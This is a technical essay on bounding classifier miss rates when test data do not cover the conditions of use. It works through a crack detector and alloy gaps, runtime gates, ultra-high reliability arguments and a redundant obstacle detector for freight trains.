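Suppose two factories produce identical collections of photographs. 2% of the photographs show obvious cracks, which the detector flags, and 0.5% show faint lines, which it passes. The miss rate is 0% in the first factory, where the faint lines are scratches, and 20% in the second, where they are cracks. An inspector who has only unlabelled photographs, however many, cannot tell which factory is which. A threshold that is safe for both has to flag most of the faint lines, which causes needless alarms in the first factory.

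*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. It applies to any method that uses only labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, unless the user assumes something about how the two are related. Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions of this kind, and unlabelled data alone cannot confirm them. For example, if dim lighting in a new factory makes the detector miss half the cracks, the number of alarms falls, and the method of Lipton and colleagues would wrongly estimate that cracks had become rarer.

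The detector's own answers cannot replace the missing labels, since it labels every crack it misses "no crack". Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, tried this substitution with a classifier that returns a set of possible labels, which should include the right one 80% of the time. After a strong change in the appearance of images from ten classes, the set included the right label 30% of the time with the old thresholds and 29% with thresholds based on the classifier's own answers. Replacing its uncertain answers with random labels raised the share to 78%, but the average set then contained almost five of the ten classes. Siahkali and colleagues can guarantee a minimum share only by assuming a limit on how much the images within each class have changed.

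Good average results can also hide a failure in one class. Han and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on clip art so that its prediction sets would contain the right label 90% of the time, then tested it on photographs. The sets contained the right label 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst of 65 classes. Setting a separate threshold for each class, still on clip art, raised the worst-class figure to 86.4%. Separate thresholds did not help an action-recognition model tested on data from different sensors, and its worst-class figure stayed close to zero.

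Choosing reliable thresholds for every class requires labels from the new setting. Han and colleagues prove that estimating the thresholds for $K$ classes to within a tolerance $t$ takes a number of labels per class proportional to $\log K/t^2$, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. They also prove that no method that uses a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

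Their procedure also needs a minimum number of labelled examples per class to return a usable threshold. For 60 classes, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the minimum is 74. For cracked and sound parts with a 5% limit, it is 86. This is more than the 59 needed to bound the miss rate alone, because the procedure covers both classes and reserves part of the permitted error to avoid overly cautious thresholds.

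Examples of rare classes also take effort to find. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues needed 91 examples of each, or about 31,400 in total. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest and they labelled that many examples at random, 59% of the classes still had no usable threshold.

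## What can be claimed for conditions that the data do not contain?

One in ten of the cracked parts in use is made of alloy C, and none of the 60 held-out images shows one. As with the cracks that nobody found, a valid bound has to assume that the detector misses them all. Let $q$ be the share of cracked parts that fall in uncovered conditions, and let $u$ be an upper bound on the miss rate everywhere else. The worst case then gives

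$$\beta\le(1-q)\,u+q.$$

For $q=10\%$, the bound depends on how $u$ allows for the change in the proportions of alloys A and B:

| Evidence on alloys A and B | $u$ | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 60, proportions unchanged | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| No misses in 60, joint worst case | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| No misses in 60, separate bounds combined | 15.0% | 23.5% |
| Unlimited data without a miss | 0% | 10.0% |

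If $q$ is known, the first three bounds hold with the same 95% confidence as $u$.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow the unknown quantity to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the range for surveys with missing answers. The overall average is a weighted average of the observed and missing groups' averages, and the missing group's average could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The width of the range therefore equals the missing group's share. For the detector, the miss rate lies between $0.9\,\beta_{AB}$ and $0.9\,\beta_{AB}+0.1$, where $\beta_{AB}$ is the miss rate on alloys A and B in use.

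Collecting more data without accounting for the difference between the sampled conditions and those the claim covers can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) simulated applying a treatment effect estimated in one population to another in which outcomes differ. As one of the samples grew from 200 to 5,000 cases, the usual bootstrap interval narrowed around the wrong value, and its coverage fell from about 50% to under 10%.

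Importance weights can't make up for the missing data on alloy C either, because the weight for alloy C is its share in use divided by its share in the test data, and the second number is zero. If alloy C made up 1% of the test cracks, its weight would be 10, and at 0.1% it would be 100. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study the related problem of certifying a decision rule from logs of another rule's decisions. For one family of such problems, they prove that the required sample size grows in proportion to the largest weight.

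*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can use the available data to rule out the worst case for inputs the data do not cover. The same data could come from a world in which the classifier is right about every uncovered input or from one in which it is wrong about all of them. A valid certificate must hold in both worlds, so it has to assume that the classifier gets every uncovered input wrong.

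Many engineers will find the worst case far-fetched, because a detector that finds cracks in two alloys will probably find some in a third. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran similarly dismissed it later because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski starts from the worst case and then adds assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each contributes. Under what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. A manufacturer that claims 4.9% for all three alloys may be right, but the claim depends on an assumption about alloy C that no test supports.

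### How large is the uncovered share?

The worst-case formula requires a value for $q$, and production records are the obvious place to look. Suppose 5% of all parts are alloy C. This isn't yet $q$, which is alloy C's share of the *cracked* parts. If a share $s$ of all parts is alloy C and these crack $r$ times as often as the others, then

$$q=\frac{sr}{sr+1-s}.$$

With $s=5\%$, $q$ is 9.5% if alloy C cracks twice as often and 13.6% if it cracks three times as often. The overall bound is 13.9% in the first case and 17.8% in the second. The manufacturer cannot estimate $r$ from unlabeled records, so it has to ask a metallurgist for a range, use the upper end, and list that value among the certificate's assumptions.

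Alloy C is a known gap, but there may also be conditions that nobody has thought of, such as a new supplier's surface coating. Good and Turing developed an estimate of the total probability of all unseen kinds, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. It works because a part that is the only one of its kind in a log would have been the first of its kind even if it had arrived last. The share of such parts therefore estimates the chance that the next part will be of a new kind.

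Suppose the manufacturer logs 10,000 randomly chosen parts and sorts them by alloy, supplier, coating and lighting. If 20 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next part is of an unlogged kind is 0.2%. For an upper limit, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the unseen share is at most

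$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 parts and 95% confidence, this comes to 5.3%. With 60 parts and six kinds seen only once, the estimate is 10% and the upper limit is 75%. The estimate is also rough in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$ for $n$ parts, so with 60 parts the typical error is up to ten percentage points.

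The manufacturer can get a much lower limit by splitting the log. It lists the kinds found in the first 5,000 parts and counts how many of the other 5,000 are of a kind not on the list. Each later part is an independent trial against a fixed list, so the exact binomial bound applies. If 20 parts are of unlisted kinds, the share of such parts is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence.

These methods require a random sample of the cases met in use, and the held-out crack images are not one. If alloy C makes up 10% of cracked parts, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 0.2% chance ($0.9^{60}$) of missing it. No alloy appears exactly once among the 60 images, so the Good-Turing estimate of the share of unseen alloys would be zero. A production log avoids this problem, but it gives shares of all parts rather than of cracked parts, so the manufacturer again needs an assumption about how often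 the unlogged kinds crack.

One logged example of a condition gives little evidence of how well the detector performs there. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing idea from conditions with no examples to conditions with fewer than a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 29 cracked parts, alloy B would count as a blind spot along with alloy C, and together they make up 40% of cracked parts in use.

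### Combinations of conditions

The number of cases multiplies when conditions are combined. Three alloys, four lighting levels and five camera positions make 60 combinations. If all 60 were equally common, on average a random sample of 60 cracked parts would include no parts from 36% of them, and covering every combination would take several times as many parts. To certify a 5% limit separately for each combination, without a multiple-testing correction, the manufacturer would need 59 cracked parts for each, or 3,540. For an outdoor obstacle detector with six kinds of weather, 20 sites and ten kinds of obstacle, the same calculation gives 70,800 obstacles.

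Testing every pair of values takes far fewer parts. Twenty well-chosen parts can include every pairing of alloy with lighting, lighting with camera position, and alloy with camera position. This is a good way to look for failures, but it cannot bound a miss rate for all 60 combinations unless the manufacturer assumes that no failure depends on three conditions at once. Even then, testing a single part per pair gives very little information about a rate.

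The list of conditions is also never complete. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that nobody can anticipate every rare case in road traffic, especially at the level of pixel patterns that have no everyday name. It adds that not every rare case is difficult. The worst-case formula treats every uncovered condition as a total failure, so it will often be far too pessimistic, but the data do not show which of those conditions are harmless.

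### What assumptions about alloy C can buy

Even a weak assumption lowers the bound considerably. With $u=4.9\%$:

| Assumption about alloy C | Miss rate on alloy C at most | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14.4% |
| The detector misses no more than half of the cracks | 50% | 9.4% |
| It misses cracks at most five times as often as on tested parts | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| It misses cracks equally often | 4.9% | 4.9% |

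The last row assumes that the alloy makes no difference. An engineer might defend this assumption by arguing that the network has learned features of cracks that do not change with the metal. Manski gives a medical example of how much such an assumption can narrow a range without any new data. Data on the patients of three clinicians put the probability of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%.

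The manufacturer can compare alloys A and B as a partial check, but ten alloy B cracks are too few to reveal a moderate difference. Even a perfect match between A and B would not show that alloy C behaves the same way.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a related argument based on similarity. Some unfamiliar cases, such as a slightly rotated photograph, are close enough to known cases that their labels follow from the known labels. A developer may then argue that nearly every case relevant to safety is either known or close to a known one. This is easy to believe for a slightly rotated crack, but for a new alloy someone has to define "close" and explain why closeness keeps the detector from failing.

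### A bound based on distance

A mathematical distance between distributions makes the idea of similarity precise. Let $P$ be the distribution of photographs of tested cracks and $Q$ that of alloy C cracks. Their total-variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of photographs:

$$d=\sup_B|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

The photographs that the frozen detector labels "no crack" form one such set, $M$. The miss rate on alloy C is therefore

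$$\beta_C=Q(M)\le P(M)+d,$$

where $P(M)$ is the miss rate on tested cracks. The added error is at most the distance, and that is the whole proof. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* uses the same argument for false alarms. If $d$ were 20%, the bound for alloy C would be 24.9% and the overall bound 6.9%.

Comparing the whole test set with the whole mix in use would not help. If photographs of different alloys never look alike, the distance between the two is 23.3%, which is how much lower alloy A's share is in use than in the test. The bound then becomes 28.2%, which is worse than the 17.8% that requires no assumption about distance.

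The same paper proves that the best possible rule for telling two distributions apart from one draw has two error probabilities that add up to $1-d$. Supporting a distance of 20% for alloy C therefore requires evidence that no rule could recognise alloy C cracks with two error rates that add up to less than 80%, where guessing gives 100%. But if alloy C is slightly darker, a simple program might recognise it with 2% error each way, which would put the distance at 96% or more and make the bound almost useless. The detector may still work well on darker metal, but total variation counts every visible difference, whether or not it matters for finding cracks.

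Evidence that the distance is small is harder to get than evidence that it is large. If one program fails to tell the alloys apart, a better one might still succeed. The paper notes that a small sample from the new setting cannot put an upper limit on the distance unless something else restricts the possible distributions. A sample from $Q$ also consists of cracked alloy C parts, which the manufacturer could use to test the detector directly.

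The Wasserstein distance takes into account how different the photographs are. Imagine pairing every alloy C crack with a tested crack so that the average difference within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the Wasserstein distance $W$. Suppose the detector's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of difference, and let $t$ be its threshold. A missed alloy C crack scores below $t$. Its partner either scores below $t+m$, for some margin $m$, or scores more than $m$ higher than the missed crack. Because the average score difference is at most $LW$, no more than a share $LW/m$ of pairs can differ by more than $m$. Therefore

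$$\beta_C\le\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{score}<t+m)+\frac{LW}{m}.$$

For example, suppose $LW=0.02$ and a margin of 0.2 is chosen before the test. If all 60 tested cracks score at least 0.2 above the threshold, the miss rate on alloy C is at most $4.9\%+10\%=14.9\%$, and the overall bound is 5.9%. The bound is lower for a detector that scores cracks far above the threshold. But $L$ has to hold for every pair of photographs, including untested pairs, and a neural network's score can change sharply after a tiny change to an image. $W$ again depends on cracks that the manufacturer has never seen.

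Researchers on domain adaptation, which means moving a model to a new setting, use a similar formula. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) gives its standard form:

$$R_{\text{new}}\le R_{\text{old}}+D+\lambda.$$

Here $R$ is the error rate, $D$ measures the difference between the settings, and $\lambda$ is the best single classifier's combined error in the two settings. Including $\lambda$ accounts for the possibility that the same photograph should be labelled differently in each setting. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the new setting. When the two settings have no inputs in common, a standard version of $D$ reaches its maximum and adds 100 percentage points (*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, 2025). The formula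 explains what makes transfer hard, but it cannot certify a miss rate for alloy C.

### Predicted and measured performance

In practice, performance in new conditions is sometimes close to the prediction and sometimes nowhere near it. Han and colleagues tested their prediction sets, which should contain the right label 90% of the time, under several changes of setting:

| New condition | Average over all cases | Worst class |
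|---|---|---|
| Human actions from new camera views | 92.4% | 80.3% |
| Human actions by new people | 88.1% | 69.9% |
| Corrupted versions of everyday images | 83.8% | 38.7% |
| Photographs, after calibration on sketches | 97.2% | 45.6% |
| Human actions in another dataset, with other sensors | 50.1% | 0.0% |

The average was within three percentage points of the prediction for new camera views and new people, but off by 40 points for the other dataset. Setting a separate threshold for each class also gave inconsistent results. On the photographs, it raised the worst class to 61.7% but lowered the average over the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. Han and colleagues note that the thresholds gave no way to predict which outcome would occur.

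Some changes have more predictable effects. Recht and colleagues found a steady relation between models' accuracy on old and new ImageNet images, which could be used to predict another model's accuracy on the new images quite well. But finding this relation required labelled images from the new test set, and a relation fitted for one change, such as a new camera, may not hold for another, such as a new alloy.

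### A few cracks from the gap

The most valuable data for the manufacturer are a few cracked alloy C parts. Bishop and Povyakalo's joint worst-case method extends directly to three alloys. With the existing 60 images and no misses at all, the bounds are:

| Alloy C cracks tested | Overall bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8% |
| 1 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 7.8% |

Including a single alloy C crack in the test set lowers the bound by almost six percentage points, because a detector that misses every alloy C crack could no longer complete the test without a miss. After five, alloy B limits the bound, and more alloy C cracks don't lower it further. The cracks still have to be a random sample of those that occur in alloy C.

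These few parts support a claim about the overall mix, but not about alloy C alone. The classifier caught all five cracks in alloy C, which gives a separate 95% upper bound of 45% on its miss rate for that alloy. That bound would not reassure a customer who buys only alloy C.

### Narrowing the permitted domain

The manufacturer can also exclude alloy C from the operational design domain and send parts made of it to a human inspector. The certificate then covers only alloys A and B, and the 10% term disappears. The bound falls to 8.6% by the joint method, or 4.9% if the proportions of A and B match those in the test.

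This works well for alloys because the order record identifies the metal before the part reaches the detector. Mistakes in the records have only a small effect. If 2% of alloy C parts are mislabeled and reach the detector, they make up about 0.2% of the cracked parts it receives, and the lower figure rises from 4.9% to 5.1%.

Excluding a condition works only if the system can recognise it in advance. The manufacturer can't exclude hairline cracks, because recognising them is the detector's job. Exclusion also requires somebody to take over when the condition occurs. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) observes that in conventional cars the driver remains responsible outside the permitted conditions. A fully automated vehicle that runs into fog halfway across a bridge has no driver to fall back on, and its makers have to show with statistical confidence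 that their tested scenarios cover enough of the conditions it will meet.

### Runtime gates

If no record identifies the unfamiliar cases, a developer can add a runtime gate, which uses a program called an out-of-distribution detector to check each input and refuse those that look unlike the training data. Suppose a gate sends 90% of cracked alloy C parts to an inspector who finds every crack. Then at most 1% of all cracked parts are alloy C parts that get past the gate, and the overall bound falls from 14.4% to 5.4%.

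The gate has a miss rate of its own, which the usual performance figures can hide. Developers often describe these gates by their AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar input looks stranger to the gate than a familiar one. The table assumes that the strangeness scores of familiar and unfamiliar parts follow normal distributions with equal spread, and sets the gate to refuse 5% of familiar parts:

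| AUROC of the gate | Alloy C parts refused | Alloy C parts let through | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 68% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 57% | 43% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 75% | 25% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | 4.9% |

Even a gate with an AUROC of 90% would let through more than four in ten alloy C parts. The figures in the last column also assume that these rates are known exactly.

The manufacturer needs alloy C parts to certify that the gate catches 90% of cracked ones. To keep 95% confidence overall, it can allow the gate's bound and the detector's bound a 2.5% chance of error each. The gate must then refuse 36 out of 36 cracked alloy C parts, and the overall bound is 6.4% instead of 5.4%. A manufacturer with 36 such parts would do better to test the detector on them. If the detector missed none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for alloy C would be 8.0%, without any gate.

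Sound alloy C parts are much easier to find than cracked ones, and they may be enough to test the gate. If the gate responds to the metal's colour and texture, a crack should have little effect on its output. The manufacturer would have to list this as an assumption, but it is weaker than assuming that the detector works on alloy C.

Inspectors also miss cracks. If they miss 20% of the cracks that the gate sends them, the missed cracks from alloy C alone add 1.8 percentage points to the 5.4%. Inspectors also spend time on the 5% of familiar parts that the gate refuses, and on a production line these will usually outnumber the unfamiliar parts.

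A buyer may therefore demand that the system handle most parts without help, which limits what a gate can achieve. Suppose the system has to decide on at least 95% of cracked parts itself and may miss at most 5% of those. Alloys A and B make up only 90%, so at least 5 of every 95 cracks it decides on must come from alloy C. If it misses all of these, its miss rate is 5.3%, above the limit even if it is perfect on the other alloys. Liu and colleagues prove the general rule. If the system must decide on a share $c$ of cases with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, no valid procedure can reliably issue a certificate when the uncovered share exceeds

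$$1-(1-\alpha)\,c.$$

For this buyer the limit is 9.75%, just below alloy C's 10%.

Meeting both demands can be hard even when the data cover every condition. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 such settings. Their procedure issued certificates in 583 of them when given the exact importance weights, but in only eight when it estimated the weights. None of the certificates was false. When they applied the procedure to a question-answering system that moved from one standard set of questions to another based on news articles, it issued no certificate.

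A gate tested on alloy C may also fail on other unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs taken through an oily lens. For a claim about new conditions in general, each condition counts as a single draw. Even if the manufacturer could draw five new conditions at random and the gate recognised all five, the gate might still fail on up to 45% of new conditions.

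## How can error rates too low to test directly be supported?

Some limits are too low to test even when the data cover every condition of use. Designers of driverless trains and aircraft controls often work with limits such as one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or 3,400 years for a single train.

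For a classifier, the number of real positives in a test matters more than the hours it runs. If a train meets an obstacle every 12 hours on average, a limit of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour allows it to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. A direct test would require 2.5 million independent obstacles without a miss. A computer that classifies ten images a second could process that many in three days, but one train would need 30 million hours to meet them. Engineers therefore look for other kinds of evidence, all of which rely on assumptions to make up for some of the missing obstacles.

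### The argument of 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much an observer can learn from perfect operation. They assumed that software fails at a constant rate and that the observer has no idea what the rate is. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

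A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and about a 0.01% chance of another 10 million. An observer may start with a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of the paper's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before testing.

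A development method's good track record doesn't help much. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all $n = 10$ attempts, the formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$ gives a probability of only 92% that the next system will also be sufficiently reliable.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

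They also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, this is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$ failures per hour.

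Testing cannot establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a failure rate of $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams writing the versions never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

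### What has changed since

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their earlier conclusion but noted that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Other doubts, such as whether the test equipment detects every failure, then limit what can be claimed. If an assessor sees a 2% chance that it does not, no number of failure-free runs can justify much more than 98% confidence. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit, because the lowest failure rate that can be supported depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

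One newer argument uses the probability that a program contains no faults. Suppose a complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and a much simpler second channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The system fails only if both channels fail, so an assessor whose doubts about the two are unrelated can put the system's failure probability at no more than one in 10 million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the system's true failure probability, which nobody knows, from the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence, which is simple to calculate for this architecture.

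Multiplying is easier to defend here because the simple channel is either faulty or not, regardless of the input, while a failure depends on the input. But a neural network that misses 4% of obstacles is certainly faulty, so the argument needs a second channel of a different kind, such as a short program that somebody can prove correct.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian analysis requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most $10^{-8}$ per hour". The analyst then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among those that fit this statement.

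Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, let $b$ be the higher limit to be certified, and suppose the system runs for $t$ hours without a failure. The worst-case prior has two parts:

- All of $\theta$ sits at exactly $\varepsilon$. Among the rates up to $\varepsilon$, this one makes a clean test least likely, so the clean test gives the least support to that part of the prior.
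- All of $1-\theta$ sits just above $b$. The claim is false there, but only barely, so a clean test is as likely as it can be for a system that breaks the limit.

Bayes' rule then gives a confidence in the limit $b$ of at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}+(1-\theta)e^{-bt}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and $b=10^{-7}$ per hour, reaching 95% takes the following time:

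| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-8}$ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million |
| 80% | 17.3 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand needs 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million, but that is still 950 years for one train. A prior confidence of 50% gives no reduction. The method shows how much of the result comes from prior belief, but it doesn't justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues note that the prior knowledge such methods need is hard to obtain for neural networks.

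A single failure can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst-case prior then puts all of $\theta$ at an error rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. To avoid this, the assessor must also state an error rate that the system cannot possibly beat.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled example by testing the classifier on many small variations of it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up the error rates:

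$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the overall probability of error, $\mathrm{Op}_i$ the probability that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the classifier's error rate within that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between examples of different classes, and make the cells smaller than that, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same true class.
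2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count the errors. A cell with labelled examples takes their label. In an empty cell, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the true class.
4. Combine the estimates and their variances, treating all of them as independent.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on three sets of points in a square, divided into 62,500 or 250,000 cells, and on two standard image collections, for which they could evaluate only the most common cells:

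| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimate from cells | Reported 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 3.65% | None |
| Small photographs | 8.53% | 23.4% | None |

For the points, all three bounds are lower than the error on ordinary test data, in one case by a factor of almost ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' robustness, meaning that their answers seldom change within a cell. But the method assumes that the data represent the conditions of use, so the test error should estimate the quantity being bounded.

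The rule for empty cells is a more likely reason to distrust the low figures. If a crack detector consistently misses the cracks in some region of images, the vote labels that region "no crack" and the region's estimated error rate is zero. The vote relies on the classifier doing better than random guessing in every cell, which is close to what the test was supposed to determine.

The reported bounds may also be too low because of an arithmetic error. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the printed figures are variances, the bounds should be about 0.9%, 1.6% and 0.8%.

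Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to larger images, where the number of cells is enormous. They compress the images into a few features, estimate how common each combination is, and test slight variations of a random sample of known images. This version rests on seven explicit assumptions. For the crack detector, it could test thousands of slight variations of 60 known cracks, but it could not provide any new cracks.

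### A freight train with six channels

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, claim a very low error rate for an obstacle detector that uses ordinary cameras. It is designed for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The tolerable rate of undetected obstacles is $10^{-7}$ per hour, and they calculate a rate about 290 times lower.

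One method starts by dividing the images that a single neural network labels "obstacle" into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps labeling it "obstacle". An image of an obstacle that the network misses belongs to none of these classes.

To check whether the classes are complete, they use the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is

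$$E(X)=\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\big(1-e^{-p_ix}\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

If 100 classes of obstacles are equally common, a tester needs to draw an average of about 519 random images to see every class. The tester then supposes that there is one more class, which the network misses and which has probability $p_u$, and calculates how many images are needed to draw every class, including this one, with high probability. If the network misses no obstacle in that many images, the tester concludes that no such class exists.

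This method takes at least as many images as counting misses in a random sample, although Gleirscher and colleagues offer it as an alternative because counting would take too many. To draw every class with 95% probability, the tester must draw the imagined class with at least 95% probability, which takes about $3/p_u$ images. For a class that makes up one obstacle in a million, that is about 3 million images, the same number the rule of three gives. The equivalence classes can still show which parts of the network the test has exercised.

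The low final rate comes from redundancy instead. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. Three such modules watch the track, and the train brakes as soon as they disagree. It therefore hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. (The full model includes sensor and voter faults, but these hardly affect the result.) With a miss rate of 4% per channel and two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, the calculation is:

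| Level | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ |
| One module | $0.04^2=0.16\%$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Three modules | $0.0016^3=4.1\times10^{-9}$ | $3.4\times10^{-10}$ |

The paper's figure of $6\times10^{-5}$ per hour for one module does not match its own inputs, but its final figure does match them. A longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), develops the equivalence classes further and adds an upper confidence limit for the error of one network. It also concludes that the combined system can meet the tolerable rate.

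The result depends almost entirely on multiplying the six miss rates, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently. The rates that go into the calculation are a smaller concern. If each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the result would still be $8.3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, just within the limit. One channel's rate is also easy to check, since 74 obstacles without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 4%. Ten times as many obstacles per day would raise the final rate only tenfold.

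### How a common cause removes the gain

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether two channels' misses are independent. For each image, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-square test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets appear unrelated, the researchers conclude that the misses are independent.

Two channels that rely on different features can still fail together. One may recognise a person by the outline of the head and the other by the legs, and both may fail when the person wears dark clothes at dusk. A test that finds no relation between the channels may also have had too little data to detect one. Gleirscher and colleagues have a better answer for weather, because cameras can often detect fog or snow, and the train can then be stopped. There is no such warning when an obstacle looks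 like the track bed.

Suppose that all six channels miss a small share of obstacles for the same reason, and otherwise fail independently:

| Share of obstacles that all channels miss | Misses per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4\times10^{-10}$ | 290 times lower |
| 1 in a million | $8.4\times10^{-8}$ | Just within it |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8.3\times10^{-7}$ | 8 times higher |
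| 1 in 10,000 | $8.3\times10^{-6}$ | 83 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8.3\times10^{-5}$ | 830 times higher |

In the last row, the common cause accounts for one in 40 of each channel's misses, yet adding the second and third modules reduces the calculated rate by only about 60%.

Channels can miss the same obstacles more often than independence predicts even if they share no defect. Suppose 90% of obstacles are easy, with a miss rate of 1% per channel, and 10% are hard, with a miss rate of 31%. The average miss rate is still 4%, and the channels may still fail independently on any given obstacle. But all six channels miss the same obstacle about once in 11,000 obstacles, instead of the once in 240 million expected if every obstacle had a 4% miss rate, because nearly all the joint misses occur on hard obstacles. The hazard rate is then 74 times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini described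 this effect of varying difficulty.

The image database raises a similar problem. The method assumes that the tester can draw at random from a large collection of obstacle images. If one obstacle in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the collection, and every channel misses that kind, the error rate exceeds the limit by a factor of eight, and drawing more images from the collection won't reveal it.

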